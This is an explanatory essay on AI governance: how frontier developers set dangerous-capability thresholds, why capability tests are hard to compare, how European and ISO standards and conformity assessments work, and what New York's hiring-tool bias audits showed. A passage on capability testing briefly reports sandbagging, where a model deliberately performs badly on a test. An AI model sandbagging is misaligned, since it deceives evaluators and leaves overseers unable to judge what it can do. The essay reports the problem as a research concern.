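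OpenAI uses two levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, so safeguards must begin during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

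The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this point until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required for the work it covered. OpenAI said a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was another reason for the slowdown.

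On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would have the model's full cyber abilities.

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, at considerable cost to the company. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it, and decided which safeguards were good enough to continue, though it also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. If the threshold had been part of an international agreement, other governments would have wanted a say in all these decisions. They would also have needed a rule for the 25 days when OpenAI suspected Astra was Critical but had not confirmed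 it.

### The same hazard, different triggers

Developers agree fairly well on which capabilities to worry about, but less on how much capability is too much. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's framework (April 2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and the first version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025). Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published the last of these.

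| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using a weapon with catastrophic potential | High: meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | One level: help to actors with low to medium resources that leads to severe harm | Yellow and red lines |
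| New biological or chemical weapons | The model replaces scarce world-class experts for a well-resourced team | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat | No separate level | No separate pair of lines |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High and Critical | One level | Yellow and red lines |
| Automated AI research | The model could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | High: like a good mid-career assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or progress five times as fast | Separate levels for acceleration and full automation | Yellow and red lines |
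| Manipulating people | No threshold | Handled outside the framework | One level | Yellow and red lines |

In the Chinese framework, a yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks a risk that the developer should not accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be released routinely. In the yellow zone, between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control access. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development or deployment. The zones resemble OpenAI's two levels, since under both the developer should strengthen safeguards first and halt later. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Those results are now too old to describe the best models.

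Matching the levels by name would still be a mistake. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known, legally controlled biological agent from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's framework would class this ability as Critical, a level that covers full automation for "regulated or novel" threats. Anthropic's policy would probably place it under known weapons, the less severe of its two biological and chemical thresholds, unless the model could also replace the experts needed to design a new weapon.

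The thresholds for AI research differ even more. To meet OpenAI's speed criterion for the Critical level, a company must improve its models by one generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that needed ten weeks would fall well short of this criterion, but it would have doubled its speed. It might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold if AI had plausibly caused much of the change and the trend pointed to further acceleration.

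Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better methods together improve models ninefold in a normal year, doubled progress would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than the 18-fold many readers would expect. Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026, after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous, and revised it again in July. Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Progress might then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before.

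The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares the speed of research with 2024, while Google DeepMind gives a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. Anthropic compares research speed with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen under those conditions. An international agreement that used the phrase "dramatic acceleration" would need to specify a baseline.

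Crossing similar thresholds can also have different consequences. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the least careful will set the pace. It therefore no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it will delay development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI similarly reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

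Critics can reasonably see these exceptions as a way to avoid keeping inconvenient promises. But the companies' reasoning also supports common thresholds, since a developer that trusted its rivals to stop at the same point would lose less by stopping. Anthropic itself recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

### What a capability test depends on

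Testers who share a definition of a dangerous capability could still disagree about whether a particular model has it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. It will probably fail if a tester gives it one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the threshold were a 50% chance of success, the model's class would depend only on the number of attempts.

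Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page about the policy that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, including letting the model reason step by step and sampling several answers to choose the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but a foreign regulator that saw only the scores could not have made that judgement.

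The wording of a test and the tools available to the model can also affect the result. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, notes that tests of AI systems' values can give very different results after simple changes in design. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework lists this as a subject for research. If its testers find sandbagging, they must either overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

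Better tests will help, but developers have been moving away from fixed tests for their most serious thresholds. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance because they might miss new risks or give warnings too early. It now asks for a strong argument, based on all the available evidence, that the risk is low. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

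That approach makes sense inside a company, whose staff know the model well and can change their methods when a test stops working. It is harder to use between governments, which can repeat a test and compare scores but may disagree about whether the same argument is strong enough.

### A threshold that states could share

Compute is the better starting point for a rule that rival states can check, because it is a single number, available before training begins, and the hardware provides some evidence that the number is accurate. But a compute rule meant to restrict dangerous models will miss some of them and burden some harmless ones. OpenAI separates these two purposes. It uses legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

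In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. Developers would promise not to exceed a limit until they understood their models better and had better ways to monitor them. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

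Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs, so a developer could not get around a perplexity limit just by using its chips more efficiently. Perplexity has also fallen as OpenAI's models have gained major new skills. By the company's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and its latest models score below 0.8.

But the score needs to be defined as carefully as any other test. Perplexity in the textbook sense can't go below 1, so OpenAI's numbers must be on a different scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Models also split text into tokens differently, which makes scores per token hard to compare. All developers would have to use the same scale and the same test text, and somebody would have to check that no model had been trained on that text. Even then, perplexity mostly measures the results of a model's initial training on text, and could miss abilities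 gained in later training or from extra computation during use.

A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The goal is appealing, but "smarter than people" would be even harder to measure than hacking or help with weapons, because it covers so many abilities.

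There is some basis for agreement across borders. Song and colleagues suggest that even competitors may want to share carefully defined risk thresholds. Contributors to their statement came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, though they took part as individuals, without committing their employers.

The most practical option is probably to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. Anthropic did something similar in its 2024 policy. It repeated its full assessment when a model's "effective compute", which also accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements since the main training run. States could set the testing threshold well below the level where they expect danger, since an unnecessary test is a much smaller burden than an unnecessary ban. They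 would still need a separate rule for distilled models, such as a duty to declare the teacher model and test any student whose teacher had crossed the threshold.

The states would then have to agree on the details of the test, including how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, how long it can reason and whether its safeguards are switched off. They could publish these conditions but keep the questions secret, because a published test for bioweapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon and would let developers train their models to pass. They would also need to decide what happens when testers cannot rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI's could not in August. Counting doubt as crossing the threshold would give developers a reason to help the testers reach a clear answer, whereas they would otherwise gain from leaving the question open.

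## The technical standards that auditors check against

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An auditor can't measure that until somebody specifies which errors to count, how to count them and what the company must record. Governments mostly leave this work to standards bodies.

### How a committee writes a standard

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the IEC run together. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. A member proposes a standard, experts from several countries draft it, and all the members comment and vote. Each country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defends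 this slow process, arguing that it draws on many kinds of expertise and builds public trust.

Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national bodies of 34 countries. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. When a European standard is meant to support a law, the work starts with a formal request from the European Commission. The Commission made its request for AI in May 2023.

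The first standard to come out of it was EN 18286, on quality management. JTC 21's draft went to the national bodies for comment in October 2025. The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication in July. The national bodies, including those outside the EU, must then adopt the text as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. BSI therefore sells the standard as BS EN 18286, even though the AI Act is not law in Britain.

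### How a standard gains legal force

A published European standard gains special legal effect only after the European Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Commission officials compare the standard with the law and with their original request. Under their checklist, requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and the text should avoid interpreting the law. The Commission described this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

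AI providers that follow a cited standard get the same *presumption of conformity* as kettle makers, limited to the requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. An authority can still act against a provider that followed the standard, but it would have to prove the breach.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026. The standard is meant to support Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act. A provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its system is accurate or that its training data are sound.

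The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If a standard fails its review, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### Which European standards are finished

The original deadline for the AI standards was April 2025, so EN 18286 was more than a year late. Most of the other standards were still drafts in the summer of 2026. The table combines Nannini and colleagues' list of drafts from early 2026 with the update in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). "prEN" marks a draft.

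| Subject | Standard | Main AI Act requirement | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Articles 12 to 14 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
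| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 | Working draft, January 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation expected in September |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10 | With the Commission in July 2026; consultation expected in September |

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that six of the most delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the national bodies approved them at the consultation stage. The aim was to finish by the end of 2026, which left little time for drafts whose consultations were due to open in September. Citation takes longer still, and for EN 18286 it came about three months after publication.

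The high-risk duties were postponed partly because the standards were missing, so a delay in a private committee helped to change when a law takes effect. Governments that tie an international agreement to standards that have not been written yet run the same risk. A rival that wanted to put off its obligations could exploit this by having its experts object to the drafts.

### What the international standards require

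ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known international AI standard. It sets requirements for a company's AI management system. The company must assess its risks, decide how to treat them, monitor the results and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, in areas such as data, suppliers and human oversight. The company writes a "statement of applicability" that records which controls it uses and why it leaves any out.

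Private certifiers audit companies against the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have certificates, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, though several cover only parts of a company's AI work. A buyer should therefore check whether the certificate covers the product on offer.

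Two newer standards support 42001. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on the *impact assessment* that 42001 requires, in which a company works out how a particular system could affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds AI-specific rules for certifiers, including what auditors need to know about AI, to the general rules for auditing management systems. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers against 42006.

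The United States has taken a looser approach. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary and has no official certificate. It groups a company's work into four functions. *Govern* covers responsibilities and culture, *Map* covers the setting where people will use the system and whom it could affect, *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers what the company does about the risks it finds. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions.

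The framework can still have legal weight. Colorado's original AI law offered a defence to companies that followed either the NIST framework or 42001 (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*), although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### A certified process can produce an unsafe product

Suppose a company sells software that moves urgent hospital scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. One control in 42001 requires the company to define how it will verify and validate the system and to document its criteria.

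The company decides to test the software on 1,000 past scans that doctors judged urgent, and to release it if it flags at least 900. The software flags 910. An auditor finds a written criterion, a test report and a manager's approval, and has no reason to object.

But the software missed 9% of the urgent scans. If it misses the same share in a hospital with 2,000 urgent scans a year, 180 patients will wait in the ordinary queue. A competitor that required its software to catch 99% of urgent scans would get the same certificate. If all the test scans came from adults, the result is also weak evidence of how well the software works on children.

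The certificate is still useful, because the audit should catch a company that had no criterion or ignored a failed test. A good auditor might also ask how the company chose 90%, but the standard contains no figure to judge that choice against. EN 18286 has the same limitation because it also concerns a company's procedures.

The European drafts on accuracy, data and bias should help auditors check the product more directly. They may not set a pass mark either, because an acceptable error rate for sorting scans would be far too strict for sorting holiday photographs. An agreed method of measurement would still help. If the two companies both had to report the share of urgent scans their products missed on the same kind of test set, a hospital could compare the products.

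### Two meanings of risk

Companies that already had a 42001 certificate hoped it would satisfy Article 17, but the Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in what their management systems are for.

ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act uses the definition from product safety, in which risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. It focuses mainly on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

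For example, a bank's credit-scoring tool might wrongly reject 300 people a year who would have repaid their loans. If the bank would have earned €200 on each loan, it loses €60,000. For a large bank, this is a small risk to its financial objectives, and it could reasonably accept that risk if fixing the tool cost more. But the people rejected could lose a home or a business, and if most of them belong to one ethnic group, the rejections may also be discriminatory. Under the AI Act, the tool's provider has to start from those harms, even if they cost the bank little.

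The contrast is smaller in practice than in the definitions. Under 42001, a company must also consider the consequences for individuals and society, so a conscientious bank would record the 300 rejections, but it would largely decide for itself how much of that harm was acceptable. The NIST framework is closer to the AI Act because it combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences and explicitly includes harm to people. Like 42001, though, it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

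ISO and the IEC have long defined risk for product safety much as the AI Act does, so the mismatch is not simply a disagreement between Europe and the rest of the world. It arises because their main AI standard is a management standard, like those for quality and information security. They could write AI product standards using the safety definition they already have.

### What a mapping can carry over

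NIST has published several mappings, which it calls *crosswalks*, between its framework and international standards. The draft of EN 18286 had an annex mapping it to 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* recommends that companies already using 42001 start from such a mapping.

Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act in detail and finds considerable overlap. All three treat risk management as continuous over a system's life and call for documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. The provider of a credit-scoring tool could therefore use one set of bias tests, model documents and decision logs for all three. This would save money, but nobody has measured how much, because Dhiman's scheme is conceptual and hasn't been tested in the field.

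An audit's conclusions are harder to reuse than its evidence. An excellent general policy on data quality would satisfy an auditor checking a company's management system. But Article 10 of the AI Act concerns the data behind a particular high-risk system, so the company would still have to show that this system's data were relevant and representative. Likewise, one well-documented dataset doesn't prove that the company handles data well in general.

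The risk ratings can differ too. A credit-scoring tool is high-risk in the EU because Annex III lists it, but a careful assessment using the NIST framework might find that little risk remains with good safeguards. Dhiman recommends recording both results and warns against averaging them, since a favourable internal score cannot cancel a legal duty. This is sound advice for governments as well, because a foreign regulator that received only a combined score could not tell whether "medium" meant a dangerous use with strong safeguards or a fairly harmless use with weak ones.

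A mapping is therefore most useful for finding evidence. Someone still has to judge whether that evidence is good enough under the second set of rules.

Shared test methods avoid some of this difficulty. As with kettles, two countries that used the same method could accept the same test report and still apply different limits to the result. JTC 21 is also drawing on ISO/IEC work on logging, evaluating language systems and measuring the performance of classifiers.

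### Labels that a computer can read

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose giving every AI system a standard, machine-readable risk label, which they compare to the nutrition label on food. The label would identify the system and its developer, state its purpose and limitations, and report on bias, energy use and the origin of its data. It would also give the system's class under different countries' rules.

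Their short example is a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Its label shows that the data came from clinical notes in EU hospitals, that training produced 75 tons of carbon dioxide, that nobody has validated the tool for children and that it is high-risk under the AI Act. It also gives a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87. This is usually one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's, so the tool might give priority to 40% of one group and 46% of the other. A country with a minimum of 0.8 would accept that figure and one with a minimum of 0.9 would reject it, without either having to adopt the other's limit.

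The same example shows how much work remains. The label gives an "equalized odds score" of 0.92 without defining it, though the full proposal would require developers to define their measures. Equalised odds is the condition that error rates are the same for each group, and there are several ways to turn it into a score. The label also places the tool under NIST's "Manage" function. A regulator learns almost nothing from this, because a company carries out all four NIST functions for every system.

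A label is only as reliable as the company that fills it in. Wasi and colleagues propose digital signatures, which would reveal whether anyone had altered the figures after signing, but not whether the figures were accurate to begin with. To check their accuracy, they want independent auditors to rerun the tests on the same data, which the label would identify by a digital fingerprint. The auditors would also need to check that the developer had not chosen an easy dataset.

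Developers might also train their systems to score well on the label without making them safer. Wasi and colleagues propose that developers explain their choice of measures, that auditors spot-check the live system, and that certificates be revoked when results in use diverge from the certified ones. These precautions are sensible, but they bring back much of the expense that an automatic label was supposed to avoid.

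The label for a distilled model would have to name its teacher model. Wasi and colleagues want this to account for the energy used to train the teacher, but a regulator concerned with the most capable models could use the same entry to decide which distilled models to test. However, the label has no standard entry for the results of dangerous-capability tests, and governments would need one before they could use the label to enforce a threshold.

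Governments could introduce labels without a treaty. The United States spread the use of a similar document, a list of a software product's components, largely by requiring it from government suppliers. A few large public buyers could spread AI labels the same way. Critics expect a fixed format to go out of date quickly. Wasi and colleagues suggest a core that changes every few years, with add-on modules that can change faster.

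### Who gets to write the standards

Once a standard affects what the law requires in practice, it matters who wrote it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom its experts worked for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The group wanted experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes made public.

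The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management standards, and the EU helps pay for consumer groups and trade unions to take part. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000.

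This only partly answers the charge. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with undisclosed clients, which was one of the group's complaints. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay an engineer to work on a draft for months, while a charity's only expert may have to follow several at once.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in 2024 that there was an "overriding public interest" in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024). The Commission argues that the ruling covers only standards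 it has cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. People may therefore be able to read a standard without learning who argued for it. The Commission has since proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standards (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

A deeper objection is that engineers should not settle questions of rights, however openly they work. No measurement can show which definition of fairness is right, for example. Suppose 60% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40% in another. A perfectly accurate tool would approve exactly those people. It treats the groups equally if fairness means that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but not if fairness means equal approval rates. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

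Defenders of standards reply that legislators should make that choice and standards should only specify how to measure the result. The International Chamber of Commerce accepts that standards can't replace government, and Wasi and colleagues would have each label state which definition it used. I find this division of labour convincing when a law is specific. But if a law requires only that bias be "appropriately" addressed, the engineers on the standards committee will be deciding a question of rights when they choose a measure, and their choice will determine much of what inspectors look for.

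Rich countries have an advantage in this work too. Every member of SC 42 has one vote, but drafting takes years of expert time, which poorer countries can seldom fund. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that standards can become trade barriers that shut out small firms and companies from the Global South. They reply that having many incompatible sets of rules already hurts small firms most, and they call for open standards, free tools and a real role for poorer countries in the drafting.

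The choice of committee also affects whether countries outside Europe get a vote. South Korea votes on ISO/IEC standards but not in JTC 21, so it would have had no vote on EN 18286 if it adopted that standard. If it relies on ISO/IEC 42001 instead, its companies get no presumption of conformity in the EU. International product standards that define risk as harm to people would give both South Korea and European countries a vote, and would remove the Commission's main objection to 42001.

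## Who checks an AI system, and how well the checks have worked

Under the EU's AI Act, the person who checks an AI system against a standard usually works for the company that built the system.

### From technical file to CE mark

The EU AI Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so from December 2027 a company will have to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the EU market. The steps are in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked.

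The company first compiles a technical file that describes the software's purpose, design, training data and test results, and how a person can oversee it. It also sets up a quality management system, the written procedures that EN 18286 covers. The 2026 amendment simplified the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

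The next step is the assessment, which for recruitment software the company carries out itself under a procedure called *internal control*. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that the technical file shows the software does too. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software match the file.

The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the software in the EU database and applies the CE mark. It must keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. After the sale, it collects data on how the software performs and normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. If it substantially changes the software, it must repeat the assessment.

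Internal control can still help. An engineer who has to record test results for each group of applicants may notice a problem, and an inspector can compare the file with the product. But the first outsider to read the file may be an inspector investigating a complaint.

### When an outside body has to check

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures for each kind of high-risk system. Internal control applies to seven of the eight areas in Annex III, covering 22 of the 25 listed uses. The other three uses are biometric: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and reading their emotions.

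A provider of a biometric system may choose internal control only if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a *notified body*, an assessor that a member state has designated. By October 2026 the Commission had cited only the standard on quality management, so biometrics providers could not yet use internal control. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

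A notified body audits the provider's quality management system and examines the technical file. It can see the training and test data, and can demand access to the model if it has no other way to determine whether the system complies.

For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the body that assesses the product also checks whether it meets the AI requirements. Jacobs and colleagues found that these assessments vary widely. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies always includes an audit of the quality management system, but several product laws let manufacturers choose procedures that leave it out. An outside body may therefore approve a product's design without reviewing the company's plan for monitoring it after sale.

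EU law does not require outside assessment for most custom-made medical devices, even when a similar mass-produced device would need it. Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties even if its mistakes could kill. The medical device rules protect patients in other ways, but Jacobs and colleagues doubt that older product laws deal adequately with the risks AI adds.

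European Union lawmakers relied on internal control because product certifiers had little experience with AI. The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses later.

The EU AI Act mostly leaves the evaluation of AI systems for employment, education and policing to the provider rather than an outside body, although *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies as responsible for it. A foreign official can tell whether a notified body took part in an assessment by checking whether the body's identification number follows the CE mark. The European Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these bodies and their numbers, according to *Article 35*, a page in its online guide to the Act.

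There may be too few notified bodies. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the European association of notified bodies for medical devices warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Before a body can start work, its member state must choose an authority to assess and designate it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, reports that Cyprus gave one commissioner both this job and market supervision, while Finland divided its roles among several authorities. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives countries more time, but newly designated bodies will still have little experience of assessing AI.

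### The same software in Vietnam and South Korea

If the company also sold its recruitment software in Vietnam, it would need an outside certificate only if the prime minister's list required one. Otherwise, it could assess the software itself or hire someone to do it.

South Korean law encourages companies to get "high-impact" AI systems certified in advance but does not require it. The law also directs public bodies to give preference to certified products, so a company that sells mainly to the government has a commercial reason to pay for an outside check.

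The same software could thus have a self-signed declaration in Europe, an outside certificate in Vietnam and neither in South Korea. Regulators in all three places might say that the system is risky but meets the legal requirements, but their evidence for this would be very different.

### Who checks the assessors

In January 2026 UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that had been out for about two years. CEPA reports that BSI was the first certifier to receive this accreditation from UKAS.

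An accreditation body examines how a certifier trains its auditors, handles conflicts of interest and reaches its decisions. It also sends assessors to watch some of the certifier's audits. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine UKAS in turn. A buyer who sees a 42001 certificate should therefore ask who issued it and who accredited the issuer.

This accreditation would not be enough for a notified body under the AI Act. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, European accreditation bodies prefer to judge notified bodies against ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for certifying products, because a notified body's work includes examining a particular system's technical file. The preference isn't legally binding, but it reflects the fact that a good auditor of company procedures may not know how to assess a model.

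Accreditation also leaves certifiers dependent on fees from the companies they assess. Legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private bodies that work under contract to providers. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so nobody can measure how much this matters under the Act. However, two other laws have required audits since 2023.

### New York's audits of hiring software

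New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

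The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. Its main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. Under the *four-fifths rule*, American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though doing so might break other laws against discrimination.

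Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices (about 3%).

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because the employer decides whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two firms buy the same ranking software, one that treats the score as the most important factor needs an audit, while one that says it weighs the score and the interview equally does not. An outsider who finds no audit on the second firm's website can't tell whether the firm is exempt, is ignoring the law, or doesn't use such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

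Employers also have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might give the plaintiffs their evidence.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 44 reports, covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

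Some audits gave almost no information about how a tool worked in practice. The law allows auditors to use test data if there is too little real data, and one audit used imaginary applicants with scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so a firm can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Such an audit may not show how the tool works at that firm, because two firms can set different cut-off scores for the same software.

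Auditors disagreed even about the basic calculation. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Since 11 auditors in one city didn't agree on this calculation, governments that want to compare audits across borders will need to specify their measures in great detail.

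Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 25 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and it rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 125, or 36%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.72. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.12.

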